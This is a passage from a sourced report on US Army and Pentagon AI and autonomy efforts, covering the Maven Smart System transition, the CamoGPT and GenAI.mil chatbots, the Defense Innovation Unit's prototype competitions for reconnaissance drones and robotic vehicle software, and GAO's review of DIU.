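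On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. His memorandum moved NGA's remaining duties for the system to a program office in CDAO. It also moved all Maven contracts to the Army's existing enterprise agreement, which will handle future purchases, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The Army signed that agreement, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, with Palantir in 2025. The Pentagon therefore buys Maven through the Army's contract, but CDAO's program office decides how the system develops.

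It is uncertain whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 22 September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the transfer as something Feinberg had ordered. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, but the request does not show that the administrative transfer is complete. Maven may also stay only temporarily at CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, because Feinberg asked for a plan that considers moving it to a new program office for connecting sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services.

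CDAO's official biography, *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, lists Solsbury as Maven's program director, responsible for helping the services adopt the system, although the Pentagon would not confirm in November who held the post. In March 2026 the Army's Combined Arms Command, part of the organization that absorbed Futures Command, announced that it would add Maven to its training and education (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). From 1 October the Marine Corps made Maven accounts available to authorized staff at every level of the covered units.

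It is unclear who owns Maven. In its message announcing the new accounts, the Marine Corps described Maven as government-owned, contractor-operated commercial software (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". Most likely, the government owns its data and its own installation, while Palantir owns the underlying product. If so, changing supplier would be difficult. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the military's main command platform could lock in Palantir for a decade. Probasco worried instead that program-of-record status could slow Maven down, since it had grown so fast because it had little formal structure. She also saw a benefit, because the services know from that status to start organizing training and maintenance.

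The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. US forces relied on Maven in the war on Iran that began in February, and Stanley said it had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) and other press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had released no findings by late November.

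### CamoGPT

AI2C began work on CamoGPT in autumn 2023 and released it the following spring. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users and a team of eight: three service members, four contract developers and a contract technical lead, according to Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*. The team installed openly available language models from Meta, Google and Mistral on the Army's unclassified and secret networks instead of training its own. Soldiers could ask questions about material they could not put into a public chatbot.

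*The US Army Is Using 'CamoGPT' to Purge DEI From Training Materials* reports that staff at the Army's training command used CamoGPT to write training programs and translate documents, and that the Army also used it to remove material on diversity, equity and inclusion. Published accounts do not give CamoGPT's total cost. Eight salaries would be a small expense by Pentagon standards, but computing for 75,000 users would add to the cost.

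The developers hoped to make CamoGPT a program of record and eventually to have a model that could interpret Army acronyms and doctrine. The Army had meanwhile opened a second service, the Enterprise LLM Workspace, and announced it in an article generated by the platform (U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*). By January 2026 the Workspace offered more than 23 commercial models, and it largely duplicated CamoGPT for everyday writing and summarizing.

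### GenAI.mil and the case for one tool

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to the whole department in December 2025. It started with a version of Google's Gemini that could handle controlled unclassified information, and later added Grok and ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Air Force's Personnel Center. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. That is more than 20 times CamoGPT's total a year earlier, though neither figure measures regular use.

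The Air Force closed its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, on 31 December. An Air Force spokesperson called it a "pathfinder" whose usage data had informed the department's approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Users lost their chat histories and workspaces, and the Air Force gave them no tool to export their work, DefenseScoop reported.

The Army kept CamoGPT but narrowed its role. A spokesperson said the chatbot had caught on because the Army had no service-wide platform, and that it went back to being a research tool once the Workspace opened (DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026)). By this account, the Workspace, also an Army tool, displaced CamoGPT before GenAI.mil existed. AI2C now uses CamoGPT to test AI agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps, before the Army uses them more widely.

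A single central tool costs less and reaches more people. The department can negotiate with suppliers once, secure one system and give every employee the same access. In 2026 Stanley made a similar argument for moving GAMECHANGER, a search engine for defense policy, into GenAI.mil, saying that users would find it more easily and be more likely to see notices of changes (CDAO). GAMECHANGER holds more than 50,000 documents, so the move also weakens the argument that the services need separate chatbots for specialized documents. The Army could in principle add its manuals to the central platform.

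The Army has better reasons for keeping its own system. CamoGPT worked on the secret network, while GenAI.mil's first model was for unclassified work. A small team close to its users can also test agents without risking a tool that a million people use daily. And because CamoGPT runs published models on Army networks, a company cannot withdraw them after a dispute. This became a practical concern in 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's models in defense work. Anthropic had supplied the language models in Maven, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees CDAO, acknowledged that the department had depended on one vendor and could not easily switch.

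This supports keeping a small research system alongside the central one, as the Army has done, but it does not justify two general-purpose chatbots inside the Army.

### Douglas Matty and CDAO

By October 2021, Douglas Matty had risen from deputy director to director of the Army AI Task Force. His official Department of War biography credits him with founding AI2C. He later directed AI research at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and became head of the CDAO in April 2025.

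Matty held the job for about eight months. In that time the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract, placed CDAO under Michael and opened GenAI.mil. On 17 December 2025, days after GenAI.mil opened, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) reported that Matty was leaving to work on Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system. There is no evidence that his Army background shaped any of these decisions, or that he treated CamoGPT differently from other services' tools.

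His deputy, Andrew Mapes, filled in until the Pentagon appointed Stanley, who had led Project Maven in the under secretary for intelligence's office after 2021.

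## The Defense Innovation Unit and Army drones and ground vehicles

The JAIC itself paid for the Black Hawk engine model, but DIU has mostly used its partners' money. According to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the services and other partners supplied more than 90 percent of the funds for DIU's prototypes between fiscal 2016 and 2023. The Army used DIU's method to buy a small scouting drone, which reached soldiers in quantity, and to develop driving software for a robotic combat vehicle that it later canceled.

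### From a problem to a production order

A project begins when a service or command brings DIU a problem. DIU's staff, who generally combine experience in defense and in the technology industry, first check that a commercial market exists for a solution. They then publish a broad description of the problem rather than a detailed requirement, and the competition runs as follows:

1. Companies have about ten days to reply, typically in no more than five pages or 15 slides.
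2. DIU and its partner invite the most promising companies to pitch their ideas.
3. They ask the best of these for full proposals and negotiate prototype agreements. DIU aims to complete the second and third steps in 60 to 90 days.
4. The winners build and test their prototypes over 12 to 24 months.
5. The service may then order production, with no second competition because the company already competed for the prototype agreement.

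DIU officials told GAO that a program office may have trouble securing long-term funding for a production order, so DIU looks for a future buyer early. It took on one targeting-software project because the military partner had already budgeted for production in future years.

One of DIU's early Army projects tried to predict breakdowns in the Bradley, a tracked vehicle that carries infantry. The journalist Sonja Jordan reported that the Chicago company Uptake received a $1 million contract through DIU to analyze data from sensors already on the vehicles. Defense One's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Keep US Army Vehicles Ready for Action* (2018) describes a yearlong pilot that started in July 2018. The project won a government innovation award, according to Route Fifty's *AI, analytics drive Army's predictive maintenance* (2019). Uptake (2019) also announced another DIU-supported contract,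 for the Marine Corps's recovery vehicles. The award and the second contract suggest that customers were satisfied, but they do not show how many failures the software predicted.

### The Short Range Reconnaissance drone

In 2019 Army platoons had few small drones of their own, while their enemies could buy cheap consumer models. The Army's aviation program office, DIU and the Maneuver Center of Excellence at Fort Benning, Georgia, searched for a scouting drone that would fit in a rucksack. The program office had signed agreements with six companies by April, and the Army promised that soldiers would have a drone "within months, not years" (U.S. Army, 2019). The six prototypes cost $11 million, according to *Small UAS search by Army chooses six companies for assessment* (Daigle, 2019).

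The companies demonstrated their drones to soldiers at Fort Benning in June. Wakefield and Holcomb (2019), two officials from the drone office, wrote in *Soldiers examine unmanned aircraft prototypes* that soldiers would fly every prototype in September, and again in January 2020 after the companies made changes. The Army hoped to decide on production by the end of September 2020. Wakefield and Holcomb mention Futures Command only for its emphasis on rapid development, and the program office that ran the project was not part of the command.

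The Army chose the California company Skydio on 19 November 2021, more than a year later than planned, and received the first drones on 6 December, Defense Daily reported. Skydio said the contract was worth $20.2 million in the first year and up to $99.8 million over five years. More than 30 companies had made proposals, and the Army and DIU had tested five finalists. Skydio credits its selection to soldiers' feedback and design reviews but gives no scores to show how close the contest was.

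The drone successfully transitioned to a program of record under the aviation office. Units began receiving it in September 2022, and the Army had equipped more than 16 brigades with it by August 2025, according to *Army begins production of second tranche of short-range reconnaissance UAS* (Ryan, 2025). But the first units got the drone almost three and a half years after the prototype agreements.

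The project also gave other federal agencies alternatives to Chinese-made drones, which the Pentagon considered a security risk. In August 2020, DIU announced five trusted drones that any federal agency could buy. They came from 18 months of work with the Army, according to *DOD Developing Small, Unmanned Aerial System for Warfighters* (Vergun, 2020). Vantage Robotics, Skydio, Parrot, Teal and Altavian shared $13.4 million to start production. DIU called the program Blue UAS and later added more drones to its approved list.

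In 2024, the Army drew on that list to choose drones for infantry companies. It selected Anduril's Ghost X and Performance Drone Works' C-100, with a first order of $14.4 million, and DIU provided extra funding (U.S. Army, 2024). Futures Command had a clearer role this time. The head of the aviation program office credited teamwork with the command and two Army training centers for the proposal evaluations and flight demonstrations. The Army made its choice within five months of asking companies what they could offer.

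The Defense Innovation Unit's *Advanced Autonomous Short Range Vertical Take-Off and Landing (VTOL)* (2021) invited proposals for the second batch of platoon drones by 9 July 2021 and asked for more autonomy. Red Cat, Teal's parent company, won. The Robot Report described it as replacing Skydio, with an Army target of 5,880 systems over five years. But the Army began issuing Skydio's newer X10D in April 2025 to meet an urgent request, and the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (2025) lists Skydio as another supplier for the second batch.

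### Software for robotic ground vehicles

The Robotic Combat Vehicle was to be an uncrewed vehicle of under ten tons that would scout for crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. The Army's ground combat program office developed it with Futures Command's combat vehicle team (John, 2023, *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*). The Army bought the vehicle and its software separately. Four companies received $24.7 million to build the first vehicles, while DIU ran competitions for the software under the Ground Vehicle Autonomous Pathways project.

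DIU's first call drew 33 responses and produced five winners, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army, DIU Partner on Prototype Software for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. One was Kodiak Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Defense Advancement's *Kodiak Robotics to Automate Future US Army Ground Reconnaissance Vehicles* (2022) puts Kodiak's two-year award at $49.9 million.

Breaking Defense's *Robotic moves* (2024) reported that by April 2024 two calls had brought in 110 responses and the project had eight companies. Forterra, Kodiak, Neya Systems and Overland AI worked on navigation, and Applied Intuition and Scale AI worked on machine learning. Anduril and Palantir competed to combine the software into one system. Overland AI's agreement had a ceiling of $18.6 million, according to Army Recognition.

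Overland AI's expertise came partly from the Army. In 2018 scientists from the Army Research Laboratory met Byron Boots, a university researcher, at a conference where he was presenting machine-learning work on small radio-controlled cars. They invited him to try his methods on military vehicles and gave him access to data on difficult terrain, sensors and software. Boots later led a team in an off-road driving program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and co-founded Overland AI in 2022. The U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) reports that the laboratory and the company tested the software together in June 2024. The laboratory was part of Futures Command, which had therefore helped train a supplier that DIU later brought into an Army program.

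The Ground Vehicle Systems Center, another laboratory in the same command, was building a competing product. It had worked for more than 12 years on a government package called the Robotic Technology Kernel, which the Army planned to make the core of the combat vehicle's software. In a 2024 test on Saudi highways, trucks running the kernel mistook speed bumps and bridges for obstacles, then stopped or dropped out of robotic mode. Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024) reports that the trucks needed a safety driver and escort vehicles and had to limit their speed.

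Industry sources complained that they saw no plan for getting the DIU companies' work into the combat vehicle. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, who ran the ground combat program office, replied that he wanted to assemble a toolkit from several companies' products rather than pick a single winner, so that the Army would not depend on one supplier. The Army considered buying individual algorithms for a one-time payment and adding them to the kernel. An industry source said some companies would refuse to sell on those terms, while Dean objected to paying a company every time the Army wanted a change. His worry about dependence was reasonable, but the toolkit would be useful only if the kernel worked.

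The commercial software had problems too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), Dean said after an off-road assessment in June 2024 that "industry is nowhere near where people think". Evaluations until then had used trails and unimproved roads, which are easier than open country (Army Times, 2025). *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts* (Minadeo, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Dean called the current technology "not that great" because soldiers had to step in so often. These are one official's judgments rather than measurements, and his program was committed to the government's kernel, but they suggest that switching to commercial software in 2024 would not have given the Army a vehicle that could drive itself across open country.

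Hours after the Army announced the end of Futures Command in 2025, Dean told his staff that work on the combat vehicle would stop and that the future of its software program was "unknown". An Army source quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* said the service did not want to commit to one company at almost $3 million a vehicle.

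That August the Army gave $15.5 million to Overland AI, Forterra and a newcomer, Scout AI, to put their software on the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier. In December Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, confirmed that the kernel, the government's own software, had been dropped. Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) also reports that the Army had changed its deals with the three companies to let them use any vehicle. DIU's project had therefore lost its intended vehicle, but two of its companies, Overland AI and Forterra, were still working for the Army after the kernel was dropped.

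### DIU's record and GAO's review

DIU made 450 prototype awards worth about $1.7 billion in fiscal 2016 to 2023, and reported that 62 had led to production. That is 14 percent, but DIU's official transition rate is 51 percent. GAO explains that the higher figure covers only projects with at least one completed prototype. Excluding unfinished work is fair, but counting by project leaves out the companies that lost. The first platoon drone competition, for example, began with six prototype agreements and ended with one production contract. DIU also values its production deals at more than $5.5 billion, but this is the most that customers could spend, not what they have spent.

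Some 85 percent of DIU's awards missed its 90-day target, and awards took about 172 days on average. DIU kept the target but told GAO it was an ideal rather than something it could achieve soon. Its officials thought a transition rate of about 50 percent reflected a reasonable level of risk. GAO does not give separate figures for Army projects, so the two cases here can't show whether the Army was better or worse than other partners at taking over prototypes.

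In August 2023 DIU announced that it would concentrate on the military's most critical needs and on buying in quantity. GAO found that DIU had no measurable goals for this new phase and made six recommendations, all of which it accepted. In May 2025 DIU replied that a working group would set numerical targets for its fiscal 2026 assessment. GAO still lists all six recommendations as open.

DIU's own available research and development funding rose from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in fiscal 2024, including $589 million in a new budget line for fielding. The increase may explain how DIU could help pay for the Army's company-level drones in September 2024.

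### The Army Applications Laboratory and the Austin office

GAO describes the mission of the Army Applications Laboratory, which is Futures Command's own link to start-ups, as similar to DIU's but without DIU's newer focus on production at scale. The organizations distinguish their projects by how mature the technology is and whether one service or several need it. In practice, this distinction was not strict. The platoon drone and the combat vehicle software both met Army needs, but the Army took them to DIU, whose contracting method and industry contacts suited products that companies were already developing.

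In March 2024 DIU opened a joint office in Austin with AFWERX and NavalX, the innovation organizations of the Air Force and Navy. The Army was not a founder, but the office was next to the Army Applications Laboratory, which the director of NavalX named as a partner (Bistarkey, *Joint Defense Innovation Space Opens in Austin*, 2024). A start-up could visit all four organizations in one trip, but their being close together did not determine which of them should take on its product.

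In December 2023, DIU had started a more formal effort, the Defense Innovation Community of Entities. By October 2024, 32 organizations were participating, and the Army laboratory helped lead the group's work on telling innovators what the forces need. Army officials told GAO that an earlier group had broken up, partly because nobody was clearly in charge and members struggled to find times to meet. The new group had clearer leadership but no way yet to assess its progress, so there is no good measure of whether it has reduced duplication.

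### The Army runs its own competitions

By 2026 the Army's program offices were doing much of what DIU had once done for them. That spring the drone office issued its own call for platoon drones. It picked more than a dozen systems from written responses and invited their makers to a fly-off in Alabama in June. It then selected Parrot, Skydio, Skycutter, Teal and Vantage Robotics for a check on whether they could manufacture in quantity (Winkler, 2026, *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off*). Winkler does not mention DIU, but the procedure is close to DIU's, and all but Skycutter were among the five companies DIU announced in 2020. The Army no longer needed DIU to find these suppliers, largely because of DIU's earlier help.

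In 2026 the Army also placed a larger order, worth $52 million, for more than 2,500 Skydio X10D drones through a distributor, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army awards $52 million contract to Skydio*. That is less than $21,000 per drone.

The same has happened with ground robots. In a February briefing, the Army's new autonomy office said it planned to adopt industry's products where it could, adapt them where necessary and develop its own only as a last resort (U.S. Army, 2026). This reverses the approach behind the Robotic Technology Kernel. It also fits Hegseth's January "last mile" instruction, although the Army's offices now run the initial competition as well for both drones and ground robots.

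In August the Army's project manager for ground robots chose six companies, including Overland AI and Forterra, to provide robots that will carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded. The Army plans to test the robots with a unit in early 2027 before deciding on production, according to *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026).
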